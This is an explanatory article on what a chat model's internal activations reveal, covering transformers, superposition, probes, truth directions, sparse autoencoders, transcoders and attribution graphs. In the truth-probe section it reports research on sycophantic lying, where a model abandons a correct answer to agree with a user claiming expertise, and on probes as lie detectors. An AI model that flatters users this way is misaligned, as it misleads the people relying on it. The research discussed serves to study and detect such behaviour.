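# What the internal activations of conversational language models reveal about their reasoning and replies

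## What are a chat model's internal activations?

A chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model trained to hold conversations. When a user sends a message, the model converts the text into numbers, carries out billions of arithmetic operations on them, and produces a reply one word or piece of a word at a time. Activations are the intermediate results of this arithmetic. Each one is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the model computes at one layer, or stage of processing, for one position in the text.

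Users never see these vectors, and the software normally discards them. But anyone who runs a model on their own machines can save the vectors or change them partway through the computation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, do both to learn how a model arrived at an answer, which the text of the answer may not show.

### From a message to a next-token score

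Almost all current chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Suppose a user asks one, "Is 91 a prime number?"

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the message into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two downloadable models with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table. The embedding doesn't yet depend on the rest of the message, so "91" has the same vector here as it would in a question about bus routes.

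The embedding is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. There is one residual stream vector at each token position, and every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it. A layer has two parts, an attention block and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If x is the vector at some position when it enters a layer, the update is:

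x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

Most models also rescale the vector before each block, which the formula leaves out.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. A head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that and all earlier positions, and turns the comparisons into weights. The head's output at position i is W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, where A_ij is the weight that position i gives to x_j, the vector at position j. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what information the head copies and the form in which it is added. At the question mark in the example, a head could put most of its weight on "91" and copy information about the number to the question mark's position.

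The MLP consists of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron computes a single number from the vector x′, passes it through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed output vector by the result, and adds the product to the residual stream. An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, perhaps "No", appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the new position. Attention at the new position draws on the activations at earlier positions as well as the words there, so information can travel from the question into the reply without appearing as text.

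Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each part raised or lowered the score of "No". Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds also stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. They saw hints that some neurons and heads cancel what earlier layers added.

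A chat model's internal activations contain a large amount of data. The table combines figures from OpenAI's model card, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), which compares 18 open models. The last column covers one residual stream vector per layer and excludes the neurons.

| Model | Layers | Vector length | Numbers per token position |
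|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 2,880 | 69,120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 2,880 | 103,680 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 7,168 | 437,248 |
| Llama 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 655,360 |

A conversation of 1,000 tokens in gpt-oss-120b thus yields about 104 million numbers, and the model accepts up to 131,072 tokens. None of these numbers is labelled. The individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

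### What post-training changes

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, 14.8 trillion tokens in the case of DeepSeek-V3. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. It changes the weights, the stored numbers that the model multiplies its activations by, but not the architecture. In the 18-model comparison, the base and chat versions of each Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen model have the same number of layers and the same vector length. Because their weights differ, the same message produces different activations in the two versions.

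Post-training also teaches the model a chat template, a fixed format for conversations. In the template for the gpt-oss models, special tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and a label identifies its author as system, developer, user, assistant or tool. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. Before the question, the input has a system message with the model's name and the current date, and a developer message with an instruction to use a friendly tone and a description of a weather function. After the question comes a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model still predicts the next token, but the text it continues is now a conversation in which the assistant's reply comes next. The markers take up token positions like any other text and have their own activations.

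Training gives the assistant in this script a character, with habits of tone, helpfulness and refusal. Some evidence suggests that this character affects activations before the reply begins. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared a post-trained model with its base version, using a tool that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. In the post-trained model, the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared at positions inside the user's message.

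Reasoning models undergo another kind of post-training that teaches them to write a long chain of thought before the final answer. The gpt-oss models put this text in a separate "analysis" channel. On AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b averages more than 20,000 tokens of it per problem, which comes to about 1.4 billion residual stream numbers. OpenAI instructs developers to remove the reasoning from earlier assistant turns. Once it is removed, later replies have no access to that text or its activations.

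Much of the early research used models without chat training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, at a time when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. A result from such a model, or from a larger base model, may well hold for a chat model, but researchers need to test it there. Base models have no trained assistant character and no trained habit of reasoning at length, so experiments on them can reveal little about either. Pairs of base and chat versions, like the eight in the 18-model comparison, let researchers test which findings still hold after post-training.

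### Neurons, superposition and directions

Early attempts to interpret activations one neuron at a time ran into difficulty because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network may represent more features (recognisable concepts or properties) than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which they call superposition. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored additional ones, which caused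 some interference between them.

Rarity matters because features that are active together can be misread, and a network can still work despite such errors if they seldom happen. For example, suppose five features have directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and each feature is measured by how far the activation points along its direction. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its two neighbours each give a false reading of about 0.31 and the other two give negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false readings and leaves feature 1 at 0.69. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62, while features 1 and 3 read only 0.19 each. The same correction then leaves only feature 2, which was not active.

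The 2022 experiments used small networks and artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far the results would generalise. But there is reason to expect superposition in large models, because far more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by about 100 to one, according to the 2021 paper.

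For several years most researchers considered neurons the wrong unit to study and turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of features from the activations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputed this reasoning. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama chat model that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs but has the same effect on the output. The neuron is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer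 of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the output towards "John". In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

Even a good one-line description of every neuron would not make a model easy to understand, because too many neurons take part in predicting each token of a reply for anyone to read all their descriptions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest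 about 286,000.

Most methods for reading the residual stream rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. If features f₁, f₂, … have directions W₁, W₂, … and strengths s₁, s₂, …, then the activation is s₁W₁ + s₂W₂ + … . Concepts combine by addition, and a more strongly present concept adds a longer vector in the same direction. In word embeddings, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

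Simple tools that assume the linear representation hypothesis often work, but the hypothesis has clear exceptions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained vectors to change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, a technique called steering. A single direction steered the model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly Hewitt applied it. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third one. Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, and a model might never produce them on its own. However, Hewitt sees no reason to call directions found by other common methods more natural, and invites critics to propose a definition of "natural" that avoids these counterexamples, allowing that one may exist. The experiments leave room for a weaker version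 of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions some of the time. But a researcher who finds a direction for a concept cannot assume that adding it, or doubling it, will have the expected effect.

### Three claims about an activation

Findings about activations can support three claims of increasing strength, and it is easy to slip from one to the next.

- **Decodable:** an outside tool can recover the information from the activations.
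- **Causally used:** altering the information inside the model changes the output in the expected way.
- **Complete:** the account covers everything that mattered to how the model reached its answer.

A baker has a clock on the kitchen wall. A visitor can read it, so the time is decodable from the kitchen, but the baker may never look at it. To find out, the visitor could secretly set the clock ten minutes fast. If the bread comes out ten minutes early, the baker uses the clock. The baker may also go by the smell and colour of the crust, so "the baker follows the clock" would be true but incomplete.

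The same is true of the question about 91, which is not prime because it equals 7 × 13. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, which is a small classifier, and it correctly predicts from the activations at the question mark that the number is divisible by 7. The information is then decodable, but it might play no part in the model's answer. A sufficiently powerful probe could even do the division itself, since the activations also carry the digits. To test for causal use, the researcher could try activation patching, which here means replacing the relevant activations with ones from a run on "Is 97 a prime number?" and seeing whether the answer changes to yes. Even if it does, the model may have another way to answer the question, such as a memorised list of primes.

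Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish, because models can often produce the same output in several ways. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A neuron may therefore contribute to an output even if altering it alone has no effect, and an experimenter who does see an effect has probably found only part of the mechanism.

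## What can a probe read from activations?

A probe takes an activation as input and predicts a property, such as whether the statement the model has just read is true. If its predictions are accurate on new examples, something correlated with that property can be decoded from the activations, though it may not be the property the researcher had in mind.

### Building a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chat model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. The researcher collects several hundred statements and labels each one 1 (true) or 0 (false), then runs the model on each statement and saves one activation, always from the same layer and position. The final full stop is a common choice of position because attention lets it gather information from the whole sentence. The researcher fits a classifier to perhaps four-fifths of the data and checks how well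 it labels the rest. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

Testing a probe on unseen data is essential because activations have thousands of dimensions. When there are more dimensions than training examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

A logistic probe converts an activation h into a probability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used this version:

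p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here μ is the average activation in the training data, and w holds one weight per dimension. Training adjusts w so that the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The resulting w is a direction in activation space.

A difference-of-means probe gets its direction directly from two averages:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

μ₊ is the average activation for true statements and μ₋ the average for false ones. The score of a new activation is w · h, and the probe answers "true" if the score is above the midpoint between the scores of the two averages.

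An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows how the two probes can differ. Three true statements have activations (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 4), and three false ones have (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This probe uses only the first coordinate and classifies a statement as true if it is above 3, so it misclassifies (2, 0) and (4, 4). A logistic probe can learn w = (2, −2). With μ = (3, 2), it gives every true statement a probability of 0.88 and every false one 0.12. Both groups spread out along the same diagonal, perhaps because of sentence length, and the logistic probe cancels that spread. It also correctly classifies a held-out false statement at (5, 5), which the difference-of-means probe classifies as true.

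Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. On the six training points above, the logistic probe has an AUROC of 1 and the difference-of-means probe has an AUROC of 0.78.

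Sometimes no single position holds enough information. Each activation already contains information from earlier tokens, but in a compressed and filtered form, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling over the sequence can recover what no one position retains. The simplest pooling method is to average. An attention probe, such as the one in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), learns which positions to weight:

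score = Σ_s α_s (v · a_s), where α_s = exp(q · a_s) / Σ_t exp(q · a_t)

The vector q determines how much weight each activation a_s gets, and v determines what the probe reads from it. Suppose that in a message of 100 tokens, v · a_s is 5 at one token and 0 at the others. Averaging over the tokens gives a score of 0.05. If q · a_s is 7 at that token and 0 at the others, the token gets 92% of the weight and the score is 4.6. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a larger version that passes every activation through a small MLP and then adds up the outputs of several attention heads.

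### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A flexible probe may do the task itself, as in the example of dividing 91 by 7. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every sentence. Since the tags followed no linguistic rule, a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

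| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise almost any tagging, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). This may simply be because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

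*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The activations still contain the word's identity when the tags are random, so a high control score can partly reflect what the activations contain.

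Researchers now design controls around the shortcut they suspect a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a chain of thought will help the model when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

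A probe can be highly selective even if it tracks only a correlate of the target property, because randomizing the labels breaks their link to both the property and everything that correlates with it. The claim in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property is therefore too strong.

### Reasoning mode or task format?

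*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines such a correlate. Philosophers traditionally distinguish deduction (drawing a necessary conclusion), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). To see whether a model represents these differently, researchers commonly train a probe to distinguish between three benchmarks, one for each kind of reasoning.

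Sahoo and colleagues followed this practice with 750 tasks, 250 each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. Qwen3-14B, a chat model with 40 layers, answered 86% of them correctly with its thinking mode off. At each layer, they fitted a logistic probe to the activation at the last input token and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a different fifth of the data each time. Accuracy rose from near chance (33.3%) in the early layers to 100% at layer 32.

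They then ran four checks on this result:

- A probe for the source dataset also reached 100%. Every deductive task came from LogiQA, and likewise for the other two, so the two probes had the same labels under different names.
- A classifier that saw only the number of answer options scored 33.3%. This is puzzling, because αNLI has two options and the other benchmarks have four. Option count should identify every αNLI task and allow a score of about 67%.
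- With αNLI removed, the probe still separated the two four-option benchmarks almost perfectly. Differences in vocabulary, style or subject were therefore enough.
- The researchers used regression to predict each activation from its source dataset, option count and response length, and subtracted the prediction. Probes on the remainder scored about 33.5%.

Sahoo and colleagues treat the fall from 100% to 33.5% as their key result and conclude that format explains the whole separation. But one of the variables they removed, the source dataset, is identical to the reasoning label. Removing its effect makes the average activation almost the same for all three groups, which leaves a linear probe with nothing to fit. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that this step may remove real signal, but they leave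 the obvious alternative, removing only the effects of option count and response length, to future work.

Two further tests did not use probes. The researchers compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three modes, and the closest description matched the intended mode 42.5% of the time. They also steered the model's activations from one mode's average towards another's, on at most 15 tasks that the model had previously got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With so few tasks, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

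The experiment shows that a perfect probe score is no evidence for separate reasoning modes when the examples of each mode come from a different benchmark. Separate modes may still exist, but to test for them researchers would need deductive, inductive and abductive tasks with the same format and similar vocabulary.

### Which reasoning steps matter?

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* by comparing steps within the same chains of thought. They asked whether activations reveal which steps a model needs to reach its answer. They gave five reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, mathematics problems from the HARP and MATH-500 benchmarks, and kept only the problems that a model solved with its chain of thought but usually failed without it. They split each chain into sentences, deleted those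 that gave away the answer, and cut the chain off where it was already enough to reach the answer.

They defined importance by removal. A shortened chain T had to pass two tests:

- **Sufficiency:** the researchers appended a phrase such as "So the answer is" and sampled five completions. At least four had to be correct.
- **Attainability:** the shortened chain had to remain something the model might plausibly write. The measure was 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(full chain)) / (PPL(answer alone) − PPL(full chain)), where PPL is perplexity, which is higher for text the model finds less likely. The full chain scores 1, a bare answer scores 0, and the threshold was 0.8.

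The researchers removed steps one at a time as long as the chain still passed both tests. They chose which steps to remove in three ways: by gradients, which estimate how strongly each step influences later ones; by a ranking that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made from the text; and at random. With gradients, between 18.0% and 30.8% of the steps remained on average, depending on the model and benchmark. Random order left 21.8–33.4%, and left fewer steps than gradients in one of the ten comparisons. Gemini's ranking left 31.4–42.5%, more than random order in all ten.

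Nikankin and colleagues labeled steps that survived to the end "important" and steps that dropped out in a first pass "removable", and left out the cases in between. They averaged each step's activations over its tokens and trained a small MLP on all layers together. On balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%, the probes scored 80.0–82.5% on HARP and 80.5–83.8% on MATH-500. Linear probes on the same input did nearly as well, with 75.0–80.4% on HARP.

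The text baselines did worse than the probes. Gemini, asked to judge individual steps, reached at most 60%, even though it could read the whole chain, while the probe had only activations computed before the later steps were written. But Gemini had no training examples. ModernBERT, a text-reading model trained on the same labels, is a fairer comparison, and it also scored below the probes. Simple properties of the text, such as a step's position, length and number of arithmetic symbols, predicted importance only weakly, even when combined.

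Further controls support the result. Probes trained on random labels stayed at 50% accuracy. Probes trained on labels from the random-order removals scored 74.9–82.6%, so the signal doesn't come from the gradients used to make the original labels. When the model read each step without the preceding text, accuracy on HARP fell to 56.7–72.7%. The main accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers report the best test accuracy at any point in training. They also describe splitting the data by step, so steps from one chain could appear in both the training and test sets.

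The experiment by Nikankin and colleagues supports the claim that a step's importance is easier to extract from activations than from tokens. They write in their abstract that activations contain more information about importance, but strictly speaking this can't be right, since the model computes its activations from the tokens. When a different model read the same chain, a probe on that model's activations predicted importance about as well. This also suggests that the information is in the tokens, and it means the signal is not exclusive to the model that wrote the chain. Nikankin and colleagues did not alter the signal to see whether the reasoning changed, so they showed that step importance can be decoded from activations, but not that the model uses it in its reasoning.

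### Probes for truth and correctness

Truth probes classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, which comes closer to measuring the model's knowledge. They are usually trained on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Their accuracy on these is close to perfect, but researchers disagree about how well they work on anything else.

Negation is a standard test. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities, using a 32-layer Llama chat model, then tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." The AUROC was close to 0 from layers 4 to 10, so the probes labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. One explanation is that they detected whether the city and country belong together, which is the opposite of truth when the sentence contains "not". The same kind of probe handled negation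 well in the middle layers.

Harder statements caused failures that choosing a better layer did not fix. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction. The direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new truth directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones.

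Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the form of statements but not their meaning by adding typos, rearranging the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They retrained the probes on the altered text, so a probe could not fail merely because it had been trained on a different format. AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original simple statements and fell in every model family tested as the wording became less like ordinary training text. This suggests that the activations themselves separate true from false less clearly when the wording is unusual.

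Researchers disagree about whether there is a single truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate linear probe on each of several question-answering datasets, found that the probes transferred poorly between them, and concluded that truth has no universal geometry. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and specific directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one dataset finds a mixture of them. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, their probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the other four, but reached only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

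In the first kind, sycophantic lying, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt called for a dishonest person's statements, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies because they broke the user's expectation. That labelling is debatable, since a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 on it, and a truth probe that fails there isn't necessarily faulty. The sycophancy result is more troubling, because users would especially want a lie detector to catch a chat model that tells them what they want to hear.

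A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, which supports the view that a general direction exists even though narrower training misses it. But its training data included both kinds of lying, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind. Post-training seems to make probes worse at detecting kinds of lying they weren't trained on. Probes trained on the four types of truth other than ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

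Probes for the correctness of the model's own answers use different labels. In Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, the model answers mathematics problems briefly, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. They then compute a difference of means from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. Correctness is decodable in this way from most attention heads. (Other probes follow the likely final answer through a chain of thought.)

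The name "correctness direction" may be too strong, because the direction may partly represent a way of answering that makes success more likely. In one of the models, correct answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", while wrong ones tended to begin with a dollar sign. When Dutta and colleagues steered selected heads along the direction, the model wrote short derivations instead of stating an answer immediately.

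### When would a truth probe reveal a belief?

A truth probe is trained on labels that record whether statements are true. If a model has absorbed a common misconception, a probe for its beliefs should classify that misconception as true, but ordinary training penalises the probe for doing so because the label is "false". High accuracy on facts that the model knows cannot show whether the probe detects the model's beliefs or actual truth, because the two agree on those facts.

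Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements that a representation can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy means that the representation is generally right about what the model can be expected to know. Coherence means that it respects logic, for instance by not marking both a statement and its negation as true. Uniformity means that the same representation works across subjects and contexts. Use means that the model relies on it when generating text.

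Current truth probes meet the first requirement on simple statements and partly meet the second, since they handle negation in the middle layers. The results on counting, unusual wording and sycophancy are evidence against uniformity, although Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe shows that better training data can help.

There is little evidence that models use truth directions when they produce answers. Ying and colleagues steered an 8B Llama model along several of these directions while it answered factual questions. On average, directions specific to one domain raised the ratio between the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction, which has the best claim to uniformity across domains, lowered it by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, useful for monitoring a model but with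 no role of its own in producing the answer. Until researchers find a direction that is both uniform across domains and used by the model, "the probe detects a correlate of truth" is a safer description than "the model believes this".

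## How are activations split into features, and how is an answer traced back to them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, whereas a probe can find only properties that a researcher has thought of and labelled. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from the activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for and which features contributed to an answer.

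### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so every feature is either off or positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both layers to minimise a loss:

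L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖W_dec,i‖

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the SAE could use thousands of features for every activation, and none of them would have to be interpretable. The second term includes the length of each feature's direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making the rebuilt activation more accurate or the features fewer.

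Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE on layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, using a billion tokens of text. Each activation in that layer has 4,096 numbers, and the SAE's dictionary has 65,536 features. On average 85 features were active at once, and together they accounted for 84.2% of the variance in the activations, so any explanation built from these features leaves out the rest.

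Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Nobody can do this for millions of features, so language models do most of the naming. In the procedure that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used in 2025, a language model reads passages that activate the feature strongly, weakly and not at all, and writes a description. It then uses the description to estimate how strongly the feature responds to each of a set of new passages. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the ranking of these estimates and the ranking of the feature's actual activations.

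A high average score can mislead because an SAE could contain thousands of rare features that are easy to describe and a few unreadable ones that are always active and account for most of its output. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

A feature's name can also be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied addition in models built by Anthropic. They mistakenly thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 tended to come next in the example texts. The feature was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Other names are too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a feature labeled "say 'during'" covers only some of the cases in which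 the model produces that word.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model, but doesn't explain how the model computed it. If the activation comes out of an MLP, each SAE feature typically combines the outputs of a great many neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explored a way round this. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

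L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + sparsity penalty

Here ŷ is the transcoder's output. Because a transcoder approximates the MLP, its features can replace the neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the explanations. In one example, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated one another, while the cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This shorter explanation misrepresents the original model's computation if the model builds up the concept gradually.

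The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the match is probably better on ordinary text.

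### Activation times gradient

Once activations have readable parts, the next step is to estimate how much each part contributed to an output. Attribution usually starts from this formula:

contribution of feature i ≈ aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the feature's strength and y is the score of the token in question. The gradient ∂y/∂aᵢ is the rate at which y changes for a small change in aᵢ. Multiplying this rate by aᵢ estimates how far y would fall if the feature were absent. This first-order estimate assumes that the rate stays constant as aᵢ falls to zero.

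Suppose three features affect the score of "Austin": "Dallas" with strength D = 2, "Texas" with T = 2, and "capital" with C = 1. In this invented model,

y = 0.5D + 3 max(0, T + C − 2)

so the score is 1 + 3 = 4.

| Feature | Strength | Gradient | Estimated contribution | Actual fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Texas | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| capital | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

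The estimate for "Texas" is twice the true value. Lowering T from 2 to 1 reduces the score by 3, but the term in brackets is then zero, so lowering T further has no effect. The three estimates add up to 10, although the whole score is only 4.

The formula can also miss a contribution completely. Suppose a fourth feature subtracts 2 inside the brackets, which keeps the maximum at zero. Changing that feature slightly doesn't change the score, so its gradient and estimated contribution are both zero, even though removing it would raise the score by 3.

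### From attributions to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating one step at a time. They run the model on a prompt, then hold its attention weights and rescaling factors at the values from that run. With the transcoder in place of the MLPs, the direct effect of a feature s on the input to a later feature t is then exactly linear:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The weight w(s→t) is the gradient of t's input with respect to s. The effects on t add up to its total input, before the threshold that determines whether t is active. Because of these thresholds, an effect that passes through several features is only an estimate.

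These effects are the edges of an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens and "error nodes", which represent the differences between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLPs. With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. This doesn't show that the graph and the model compute the output in the same way, because the error nodes correct for any difference between the transcoder and the MLPs.

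A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the token "Austin", then the path has a strength of 20%. If A is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the total over paths of every length is

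B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes by nine-tenths and the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Finally, they group similar features by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might identify the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

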